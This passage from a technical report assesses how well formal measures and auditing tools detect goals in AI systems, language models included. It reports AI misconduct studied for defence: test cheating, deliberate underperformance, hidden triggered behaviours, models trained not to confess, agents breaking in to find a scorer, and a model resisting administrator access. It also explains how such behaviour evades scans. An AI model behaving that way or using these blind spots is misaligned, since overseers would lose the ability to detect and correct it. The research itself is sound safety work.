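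The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. The optimal policy depends on which boundary is chosen.

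To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall moves, but the energy comes from elsewhere. They use the work of Kenton and colleagues to make this distinction precise, and point out that whether something counts as the source of its action depends on the choice of causal variables.

For goals, they note that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so something has to rule such goals out. They mention Occam's razor as one principle that people have tried, citing Armstrong and Mindermann. That paper argues that Occam's razor is not enough, so it supports their case more strongly than they suggest.

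For adaptation, they rely on the ambiguity already met with language models and their prompts: the answer depends on which changes in behaviour count.

A frame in their sense is a set of four choices, one for each condition, and these correspond closely to the table at the start of this section. The Bayesian method requires a boundary and a set of goals, and causal discovery requires a list of variables and a decision about what counts as a change of policy. Abel and colleagues are right that these methods do not avoid the problem, but their examples do not show that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. Two frames can give different answers without being equally good for a given purpose. For example, a passenger's speed can be measured relative to the train or to the platform, but the speed relative to the platform is the one that matters to someone about to step off.

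### The mouse with no cheese, and other objections

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard raise several objections specific to MEG. One involves a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering does as well as a determined search. They conclude that, without some qualification, any agent would count as directed at anything outside its influence.

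MEG does have such a qualification: a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it doesn't harm detection, because a tester would respond to a high score, not to a tie at zero. The example is more troubling because it shows that MEG can miss a goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid does seem to be after cheese, but it scores zero for that goal. The tester would have to put cheese in the grid to find out whether the mouse is after it.

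In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the verdict depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility. But for the goal of ending up in the black hole, the definition of MEG gives a score of zero, because all policies have the same average utility. The score could be positive if the target variable also recorded how long the mouse took to fall in, so the result again depends on the choice of target variables.

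Rajcic and Søgaard's objection from granularity is harder to answer. One can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and they see no general way to tell the original goal from the more specific one. For example, does a mouse that wants cheese want this piece or any piece? Does it want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or only stop being hungry? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? They draw a parallel with a language model that tries to stop administrators from gaining full access to the server that holds it, where the same questions would arise.

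MEG can compare two such goals if the tester has observed situations in which they predict different behaviour. If she has only used cheddar, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" have the same score, so she needs to try mozzarella to distinguish them. She can't test every refinement of a goal, so some ambiguity will remain, but she may not need to remove it. If a model keeps blocking administrators, that is worth investigating even before she knows whether it blocks all of them or only those who might change its weights.

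In the last example, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If they are competing and one heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and MEG assumes a graph without loops. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

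The loop comes partly from how the example is set up. If the mice move at the same time, each can see only the other's previous move, and a graph with a separate variable for each step has no loop. The tester can also score one mouse at a time and treat the other as part of the environment. Bluffing then poses no special difficulty, because a good planner will sometimes head away from the cheese if the second mouse reacts to its moves. This approach fails when each mouse adapts its whole policy to the other's, as with the racketeer and the shopkeeper in the discussion of causal discovery. This is a serious limitation because many AI agents now work alongside other agents.

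Researchers disagree about whether looking inside the system could make these choices unnecessary. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network's algorithms might reveal which variables its goals concern. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because it involves only two artificial tasks and simple classifiers reading raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their choice of classifier may partly explain the result. They also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed at cheese without representing cheese.

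### Fixing the frame beforehand

The methods' designers would accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" in their paper's title, and Kenton and colleagues describe the choice of variables as a frame. MEG is, by design, relative to its target variables or class of utility functions. Rajcic and Søgaard, in turn, say that goal-directedness measures are not fundamentally misguided and may be useful if people state the assumptions openly and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

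A relative measure can still serve as a detector if the tester fixes the frame before she sees any results. For MEG, she would write down the decision and target variables, the class of utility functions, the situations and the score at which she will raise an alarm. To choose that score, she could first use the same frame to test systems she understands, such as one that acts at random, one that follows a simple reflex and one trained to pursue a known goal. As another check, she could compare the results with human judgements, as Orseau and colleagues suggest for their own method.

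The tester can also use more than one frame. Suppose she writes down 1,000 hypotheses in advance, each specific enough to give a probability for the recorded behaviour, and keeps the one that beats chance by the most. She should then require an extra ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence to keep the risk of a lucky fit as low as it would be with one hypothesis. A long record can provide that much. MEG also fits the utility function to the behaviour, so it would need a larger margin, which she could estimate from systems she already understands.

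Fixing the frame limits what a scan can find. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents seem to have been looking for information about the scorer. A tester whose target variables covered only the test's answers could have missed this. A list of every file and service the agents gained access to would have been more likely to include that information, and she could have made the list without guessing their motive. So a fixed frame must contain something that pursuing the goal would affect, even if it doesn't contain the goal itself.

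Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance might provide a principle for preferring the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. If a tester chose the frame this way from the same runs she later scored, she would be fitting the frame to the behaviour, much as one can fit a utility function to it. She can avoid this by choosing the frame on one set of runs and computing the score on another.

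## What would a scan flag by mistake, and what would it miss?

A tester who chooses her frame carefully can still get a false positive by chance. Suppose she watches the coin-tossing mouse described at the start of this report once in each of ten mazes, each with a left and a right exit, and allows every utility function of the maze and the mouse's final position. One of these functions rewards exactly the ten exits the mouse happened to take, so the estimated score is 0.69 nats per decision, the highest possible, although the true value is zero.

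A scan can flag a system by mistake when it estimates the score from recorded runs instead of computing it from the policy itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe their known-goal scores in CliffWorld as deterministic, which suggests that they computed them from the policies and not from samples. The near-zero scores of their almost random agents are therefore only weak evidence that scores estimated from short records would also be near zero for such agents.

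Repetition reduces the error. If the mouse visits each maze ten times, the best fit gains only about 0.05 nats per decision by luck. As a rule of thumb for long records, each number the tester can adjust adds about half a nat over the whole record. With one such number per maze, the total is about 5 nats for ten mazes and 500 for a thousand. A language model rarely receives the same conversation twice, so a record of its behaviour is more like the record of a mouse that runs each maze once.

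### Fresh runs and shuffled moves

One safeguard is to test the fitted goal on behaviour that the tester did not use to find it. She fits the utility function and β to the first ten runs, keeps both fixed, and scores a new run in each maze. She also has to cap the confidence of the predictions, because a perfect fit sends β to infinity, and a single wrong prediction would then cost infinitely many nats. With a cap of 99%, the fit scores 0.68 nats per decision on the old runs. On fresh coin tosses its average score is

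0.5 × ln 0.99 + 0.5 × ln 0.01 − ln 0.5 = −1.6 nats per decision.

If she adjusted β again on the new runs, the score could not fall below zero and she would lose this warning.

A mouse that does have a goal can also fail the check. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the tester again fits a separate preference for each maze. She is then treating the mouse's occasional mistakes as preferences. A fresh move matches the recorded one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the fit scores about −0.8 nats per decision. The single goal "get the cheese", with a confidence of 80%, scores 0.19 nats per decision on average. A negative score is therefore evidence against the particular fit, and the tester should try a goal that covers many mazes at once before she concludes that the mouse has no goal.

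Comparing a system with random ones, as suggested earlier for choosing an alarm threshold, also exposes lucky fits. In the ten mazes, every coin-tossing mouse scores 0.69 nats, so that score shouldn't raise an alarm. When only goals about cheese are considered, 11% of coin-tossing mice score at least as high over ten runs as a mouse that reaches the cheese eight times. This includes mice that avoid the cheese at least eight times, because MEG gives them the same scores. Over 40 runs, only about 1 in 5,500 coin-tossing mice score at least as high as a mouse that reaches the cheese 32 times.

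Alternatively, she can keep the system's own moves and shuffle them among the situations. Shuffling preserves overall habits that a random policy lacks. A clockwork mouse that always goes left outscores random policies on the goal of ending up on the left, but its shuffled record is identical to the real one, so its score does not stand out. Shuffling works only when each choice is separate from the others. In a maze with several turns, each move determines the next situation, so the tester would have to run other policies in the maze instead.

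Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a comparison of this kind on language models in *IR³*. They infer a reward function from a model's replies, split it into features, and look for features that contribute unusually much to the reward on examples of bad behaviour. To estimate how often a feature would score this high by chance, they compute the same score for about 1,000 random sets of ordinary examples. Because they test many features at once, they also apply a correction designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features they flag.

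None of these checks catches systematic mistakes. The toy train whose rails lead to a balloon would reach it again on new journeys and beat every random policy, so a scan would still flag it.

### When goal-directed systems are rare

When goal-directed components are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 100,000 components of its AI systems, of which 1 in 1,000 is goal-directed. Its detector catches 99% of the goal-directed components and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 99 correct alarms from the 100 goal-directed components and 999 false ones from the other 99,900, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

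An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a component is goal-directed by 99, which is 4.6 nats of evidence. Goal-directed components are so rare that reaching even odds takes 6.9 nats. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 9,000 ordinary components.

If the company added a second detector of the same quality, with independent errors, and acted only when both agreed, the share of correct alarms would rise to 91%. But independent errors are hard to arrange. Scoring the same component on fresh runs would remove most lucky fits, but a component like the toy train would cause errors in both detectors for the same reason.

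The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. If half of all components were goal-directed, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The Bayesian comparison includes the base rate explicitly in its prior, and the even prior in the 2018 experiments amounts to assuming that half of all systems are agents. MEG and causal discovery don't include a base rate, so the tester has to account for it when deciding what to do about an alarm.

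### Goals that the tester's situations never bring out

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that actually occur, and that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores. For example, two mice follow the same rule everywhere except at the entrance, where one takes the left door and the other the right. The left door leads to a maze where exactly one route, 20 steps long, reaches the cheese in time. The first mouse takes that route and scores 28.4 nats for getting the cheese. The right door leads to a maze without cheese, so the second mouse scores almost zero, although it would have found the cheese just as reliably behind the left door.

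A scan can also miss a goal that is rarely triggered. If only 1 situation in 10,000 triggers the goal, a random sample of 1,000 situations has less than a 10% chance of including one. The tester would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

Even if the sample includes the trigger, averaging can hide its effect. Suppose a mouse always goes for the cheese when a bell rings, which happens in 1% of runs, and otherwise goes for it with 50% probability. Its score for cheese is about 0.00005 nats per run. The score rises to 0.007 if the tester adds the bell to her target variables, and to 0.69 if she looks only at runs with a bell. She could score many kinds of situation separately to find such cases, but each additional search makes it more likely that some goal will fit by chance.

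Language models can have triggers of this sort. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted five of them. One model fails to warn users about clear dangers, but only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its replies. Each model had a matching control without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour, collecting 100 replies from each model with each method, and found that the models with hidden behaviours and their controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

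The researchers could tell the models with the bad behaviour from their controls by training both further. They gave each model examples of the behaviour without the trigger, and let the training change only a small random fraction of its parameters. When this fraction was 5%, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger for this test, but she has to name the behaviour to write the examples. She could work through a list of behaviours, but she would find only those on the list.

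Changing the situations can also alter the results for a single model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents test scenarios for another. A panel of models scored the results from 1 to 10. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the average score for cheating rose from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case when the scenario-writing model could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of that increase also appeared when the scenario-writing model received only a short summary of the benchmark, so even small differences in preparation can change what a test finds. In another case, giving the scenario-writing model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. The tested model was the same before and after each change.

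A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which Slater and colleagues call a growing concern as models become more capable. More test runs would not solve this problem for a scan, because the model could recognise those as tests too.

### Clumsy goals and shared goals

A system that pursues a goal badly gives little evidence of it in each run. Suppose the tester wants 6.9 nats of evidence, enough to raise odds of 1 in 1,000 to about even. She would need 10 runs from a mouse that always reaches the cheese and about 36 from one that succeeds 80% of the time. A mouse that succeeds 55% of the time provides only 0.005 nats per run, so she would need about 1,400 runs. She can still detect the goal from a long record if she uses the total rather than the score per run, and if the mouse's behaviour stays the same throughout.

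Missing a system that pursues its goal badly matters because a model that is clumsy during testing might do better after further training or with better tools. Causal discovery can also miss such agents. A mouse that can't work out how a slippery floor should affect its choices won't adapt when the tester changes the floor, so the method won't identify it as an agent.

Several systems can also share a goal that none of them shows individually. Suppose a hatch opens only if two mice go in the same direction. The mice agree on a direction before each run with squeaks that the tester cannot hear, and over many runs each goes left half the time. If she scores one mouse and treats the other as part of the environment, either direction seems to open the hatch half the time, so the score is zero. If she scores the pair together, there are four possible joint moves, and she can predict from the goal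 of opening the hatch that the mice will make one of the two matching moves, so the pair scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69 nats per run.

She would therefore have to consider groups as well as individuals. Twenty systems can form more than a million groups, so if she checked them all and picked the highest-scoring one, she would need about 14 extra nats of evidence to guard against luck. Knowing which systems can communicate would shorten the list. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared a message board, which is a good reason to examine them together. Causal discovery does not solve the problem, since it can merge two agents with the same goal or miss one that works through another's reactions.

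### Learning the error rates from planted objectives

To measure how often a scan goes wrong, a tester needs systems for which she knows the right answer. Researchers can create such a system by training a language model to have a hidden objective. They then ask people who don't know the objective to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. That is encouraging, but with so few teams the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same objective, so the result does not show how well they would have done with others.

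*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the same limitation in a game where investigators looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The game had ten specially trained models and one team of investigators, which the researchers consider too few to estimate detection rates. The investigators cannot play again because they now know the answers. Several techniques looked promising after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming, but they do not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge. The same caution applies to a formal measure if someone chooses its target variables after learning what a model was trained to do.

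For their own benchmark, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that can repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

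The investigator questions a model and finally makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With summaries of tests by Petri | 30.9% |
| With the best additional tool | 58.0% |
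| Hardest group of models, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

The best tool has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, outside the usual chat format. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had undergone the stronger training against confession.

Petri's summaries helped the investigator identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator relied too heavily on Petri's suggestions and asked fewer questions of its own. A formal score could mislead an investigation in the same way if it is high for the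 wrong variable.

All 56 models have a behaviour to find, so these success rates are not detection rates. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An investigator who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and be right for 71% of the models without asking any questions. The AI investigator had no such list, so its results do reflect real searching, but the number of wrong guesses still matters.

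*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more impressive success rate for a method that looks inside the model. The researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse, in each of two models. In all six runs, the top-ranked internal feature was connected with the planted objective. However, the method ranked features by how differently they responded to harmless prompts and to prompts that brought out the objective, so someone who did not know the objective would not have known which prompts to compare.

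### Would a clean model look clean?

Language models can seem to have hidden goals even when nobody has planted one. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training. It claimed, for example, to have a hidden objective that it was not supposed to disclose. Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 models from this same model, so a confession from one of the 56 would not by itself show that the planting had worked. They also found that an internal adjustment meant to make the models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

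*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that address this problem. According to these instructions, a model without a planted behaviour may still invent a goal, but invented goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next. Checking whether the answers are consistent is a verbal version of testing a fitted goal on fresh runs. Under the same instructions, the auditor must commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence is weak. This presumably helps it find more planted behaviours but also produces more false alarms on clean models.

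It is also hard to be sure that a model is clean. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviours that Llama already had, so an investigator might correctly report one of these and get no credit. The planting can also be too weak, leaving little to find. Before testing their method on a version of *AuditBench* built on a smaller model, Kane and colleagues selected seven models by how clearly they showed the planted behaviour. Without such a check, a tester could blame the detector when the planting had failed.

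### The formal methods have not had this test

No published work seems to have tested MEG, the Bayesian comparison or causal discovery on language models with planted objectives, so their error rates as detectors in such models are unknown.

The closest work uses inverse reinforcement learning on models whose training reward the researchers know. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward by comparing replies from before and after training. Many reward functions fitted the replies, so they calculated a probability distribution over the functions and narrowed it over five rounds of new data. A fresh model trained on the reward inferred in the first round produced evasive fragments that avoided toxicity but made little sense. Rewards inferred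 in later rounds worked about as well as the true reward.

Their distribution could also help with situations the tester has not sampled, because the inferred reward becomes less certain for unfamiliar text. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a measure of distance from the data they used. Part of the correlation follows from the mathematics, because their reward is a weighted sum of features, and uncertainty about the weights makes the reward more uncertain when the features take extreme values. The uncertainty is still a useful warning, and MEG provides nothing comparable.

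Beigi and colleagues did similar experiments with five known reward models. Their reconstructed rewards ranked replies much as the real ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They claim in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results do not support this. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour to identify the bad parts of a reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for behaviour nobody expected.

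This approach is mathematically close to MEG. It assumes that training raises the probability of a reply exponentially with its reward, much as a soft-optimal policy favours better actions exponentially. But it starts from the model before training, whereas MEG starts from pure chance. The inferred reward of a reply is therefore the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. Such a function exists for almost any two models, even if someone made the second by changing the first at random. Recovering a known reward therefore shows that the method can describe a goal when there is one, but not how often it would describe a goal when there is none.

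A test of the formal methods would need models with planted goals and suitable controls. *AuditBench* includes models that could serve as either. One is supposed to want users to become attached to it and steers conversations in that direction, which is a goal in the sense of this report. Another has only a habit of becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. A good measure of goal-directedness might correctly give the second model a low score, although Sheshadri and colleagues would count this as a miss. Models with planted habits would make good controls because they would show whether a method can distinguish a goal from a habit.

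The number of controls also matters. If a tester scanned 56 clean models without a false alarm, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about 5%. At a rate of 5%, just 2% of the alarms in the earlier example would be correct. To show that the rate was below 1 in 9,000, she would need to scan about 27,000 clean models without a false alarm. That is feasible for small simulated policies in a gridworld, but a laboratory is unlikely to train that many large language models.

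## How do the methods fare beyond small test worlds?

The published experiments with the three methods used small gridworlds or were worked out on paper. In larger worlds, all three methods take a lot of computation, each for a different reason.

### Counting the work

In the Bayesian comparison, evaluating devices takes little computation because the formula for L(device) needs only a count of what the triangle did in each context. Evaluating goals takes more, since Orseau and colleagues had to solve the Markov decision process once for each of the four balloons and then go through the record once for each. Goal switching multiplies the work of going through the record by 50, the number of error rates in the mixture. A million candidate goals would require solving a million decision problems.

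The universal version can't be computed because it averages over every program, and no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce an output. Applying it to agents would also require working backwards from the behaviour of AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal for the class of all computable environments and is itself uncomputable. The speed prior avoids the problem of programs that never finish, but it still requires far too much computation to be practical.

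MEG adjusts a utility network gradually instead of going through a list of goals, but it repeats soft value iteration after every adjustment. In CliffWorld, one backward step covers 40 squares, and with four directions and two possible winds it adds up 320 terms. If a run lasts 50 steps and the search takes 1,000 adjustments, the total is 16 million terms, which a laptop can handle easily. But the number of states multiplies with each thing that can vary. If the same grid held five things that could each be on any square, it would have about 100 million states. With ten, it would have about 10¹⁶.

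MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG may be intractable for high-dimensional problems, and they mention estimating the soft values from samples instead. This would give only an approximate lower bound. It could cause false alarms, because an approximate policy might happen to predict the system better than any truly soft-optimal policy does, which would make the score too high.

In a simulation, running the other policies that MEG requires takes only computer time. But if the system orders medicines for a hospital, the tester can't reasonably let the soft-optimal policies place real orders, because those with a low β are nearly random. She would first need a good simulation of the hospital.

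Causal discovery takes the most computation of the three methods. Algorithm 1 tests each ordered pair of variables under every combination of settings of the others. The example of the mouse on the icy floor has six variables, and so 30 ordered pairs. If each variable has two settings, the four variables outside a pair have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which makes 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. The algorithm can stop early on the seven pairs that have an arrow but must finish the other 23, so it needs at least 23 × 16 + 7 = 375 comparisons.

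With 20 ordinary variables and their 20 mechanisms, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs, each with 38 other variables to hold fixed. That makes 1,560 × 2³⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. At a million per second, the comparisons would take almost 14 years. The tester can reuse each experiment in many comparisons, but that still leaves about 2 × 10¹³ experiments.

Assuming two settings per variable is also optimistic. The correctness proof assumes that the tester can impose any deterministic rule on a variable. If a yes-or-no variable has five yes-or-no causes, there are 2³² such rules, or about 4.3 billion. Each comparison also requires many runs, since estimating a single probability to within five percentage points takes nearly 400.

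### What faster causal discovery would assume

Much of this work goes into checking for arrows that the definitions rule out. An event in a single run can't change a mechanism, because the mechanisms are settled before the run begins. A tester who assumes this can ignore the ordinary variables while looking for arrows among the 20 mechanisms, which reduces the number of comparisons to 380 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million. But she loses a safeguard, because Algorithm 1 treats a forbidden arrow as a sign that something is wrong with the list of variables. Even the reduced set of comparisons may be impractical if one of the mechanisms is a neural network's policy. To see how that policy responds to every combination of the other 19 mechanisms, she would have to retrain the network 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) times.

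She could save far more by starting from one standard setting and changing one variable at a time, which takes about 40 experiments. These would show her what each variable affects, directly or indirectly. To separate direct effects from indirect ones, she would have to rely on statistical patterns, which can mislead if an unlisted variable influences two listed ones.

The tester would also have to assume that every effect is visible from the standard setting. This assumption can fail, as it does for the mouse on the icy floor. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side in the standard setting, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the ice doesn't matter to it.

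Kenton and colleagues say that standard fast methods could replace their procedure for the ordinary variables, whose arrows never form loops. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, for example when two agents adapt to each other, so the mechanisms require methods that allow loops. Such methods usually gain speed by making more assumptions.

### Tokens, tool calls or whole tasks?

A mouse's states and actions are fairly obvious, but for a language model the tester has to decide what counts as a state or an action. Suppose an AI agent deals with a software bug by making 30 tool calls (requests to run a program or open a file, for example), each 100 tokens long. The tester could treat each token as an action, record only which of 20 tools the agent used in each call, or record only whether it fixed the bug, faked a fix or gave up.

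| What counts as an action | Decisions | Options per decision | Possible sequences | Highest possible MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token | 3,000 | 100,000 | 10^15,000 | about 34,500 nats |
| A tool call | 30 | 20 | about 10³⁹ | about 90 nats |
| A whole task | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.1 nats |

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) sets up its problem at the level of tokens. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the environment only appends the chosen token. Soft value iteration is infeasible here because it would need a value for every possible text.

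The tester can, however, find a reward without any search. With β = 1, a soft-optimal policy satisfies

ln π(token | text) = r(text, token) + V(text with token) − V(text)

where r is the reward for the token and V is the soft value of a text. Setting V to zero everywhere is consistent, because the probabilities add up to 1, and it makes the reward the logarithm of the token's probability. This is the uninformative utility function already described for a model scored against its own text. Choosing another V gives another reward, but when the rewards for a whole text are added up, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last.

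*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this identity to show that, under standard assumptions, training a model to imitate example replies is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The resulting model therefore provides a reward for each token, which can guide further training. This reward reflects which tokens the examples made likely, but does not measure how goal-directed the model is.

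When an agent makes tool calls, the environment is the computer it works on. The target variables can be files, messages or test results, which are closer to what a tester wants to know about. She can run other policies in a copy of the computer, but if each run takes a minute and she averages 100 runs for each of 1,000 adjustments, one search takes 69 days on a single machine.

She could make the values easier to calculate by summarising the state as ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tests pass and whether the agent has opened a certain file. That leaves only 1,024 states. But what happens next may depend on facts outside the summary, in which case the model is no longer a Markov decision process. Also, if she records only the name of the tool, deleting a temporary file and deleting a security log would count as the same action.

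She can calculate MEG by hand if each task is one decision with three possible results. Each task then provides at most 1.1 nats of evidence, so she needs seven tasks to collect 6.9 nats, even if the agent fakes the fix every time. Someone also has to sort the results into categories, and she can include "faked a fix" only because she thought of it beforehand. Simplifying the problem this way therefore brings her back towards naming a goal.

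### Training a classifier instead

Xu and Rivera's classifiers avoid the search for a best utility function and so need less computation. Xu and Rivera use both rewards drawn at random for the whole world and sparse rewards, which are given in only a few places. They treat sparseness as a stand-in for simplicity, because a goal tailored to a policy usually has to specify rewards in many places. They also expect a policy that does well on a sparse reward to look far ahead, since it may have to take many steps before it gets any reward.

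Their measure can therefore compare any two of three procedures for generating a policy: choosing actions at random, finding a near-optimal policy for a dense reward (one that covers every state or transition), and finding one for a sparse reward. The score is how many times more likely a policy is under one procedure than under the other.

Nobody can calculate those probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the procedures. If the classifier assigns a new policy a probability p of coming from the more goal-directed procedure, Bayes' rule gives a ratio of p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9, or 2.2 nats. Training takes most of the computation. The larger of their experiments with simulated worlds took about three hours on a laptop.

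In worlds of 10 states, the classifiers could separate reward-based policies from random ones, but their features were not enough to separate sparse rewards from dense ones. Telling reward-based policies from random ones also depended on the kind of world. When all the transitions were random, hardly any two of 10,000 sampled reward functions had the same optimal policy. The optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to distinguish a policy that was optimal for some reward from a random one.

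The next test was Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on dense rewards and 50 on sparse rewards, which were limited to about five states. A small neural network learned to tell the two kinds of policy apart, even for policies outside its training data.

The classifier did much worse on policies from other sources. It labeled taxis as trained on dense rewards when they had been trained on the game's usual reward, which is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas the sparse rewards in the training data could be collected repeatedly.

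In a further, more damaging test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made the policy less goal-directed. The classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They then swapped actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north where it had driven south and dropped passengers off where it had picked them up. The ratings still did not change. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably responding to something like how often a policy stays where it is. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the body of their paper that the classifiers "properly measure a consistent property that is goal-directedness". However, they call the Taxi results inconclusive and point out that there is no agreed right answer to check a classifier against.

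Xu and Rivera's last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and needed only one graphics processor. They trained some copies on every token of worked answers to mathematics problems, as a stand-in for dense rewards, and others on one or ten random tokens from each answer, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations distinguished the two kinds, and it also ranked models trained on a second set of mathematics problems in the right order. Its accuracy was above 70% for densely trained models. It also labelled a model trained on human preferences as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call tentative.

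This probably has little to do with goals. If the tokens are chosen at random, the error on a few of them is on average the same as the error on all of them. Both kinds of training then have the same objective and differ mainly in how much the model learns from each example. So the language-model classifier measures how the model was trained, whereas the ratio in the small worlds was at least meant to measure how goal-directed a policy is. Xu and Rivera also tested only one family of models, and they say the classifier may have learned peculiarities of their training procedure.

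### Inferring rewards from language models

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models more extensively than any of the three formal methods. One use is training, as in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) optimize whole sequences of text instead of the likelihood of each token separately. They also extract reward functions, but they aim to build better models and do not test whether an existing model has a goal.

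Joselowitz and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to audit models. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, and then tried to recover the reward used in training. To do this, they paired non-toxic outputs from a trained model with toxic outputs from the original one, and trained a single layer on top of the original model to score the non-toxic outputs higher. The table shows how well the inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences in a test set, and how often each model produced toxic text before and after training.

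| Model | Accuracy of inferred reward | Toxic before | Toxic after training on the real reward | Toxic after training on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 84.2% | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million | 88.5% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

New models trained on the inferred reward were about as toxic as those trained on the real one, so the inferred reward was a good substitute. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem, because half the test sentences were toxic and guessing would have scored 50%. The inferred rewards also matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the real reward did, so they were not exact copies of it. Joselowitz and colleagues chose the pairs by toxicity, which gave the method information about what to look for. It might have learned to recognise toxic text without learning much about the trained model.

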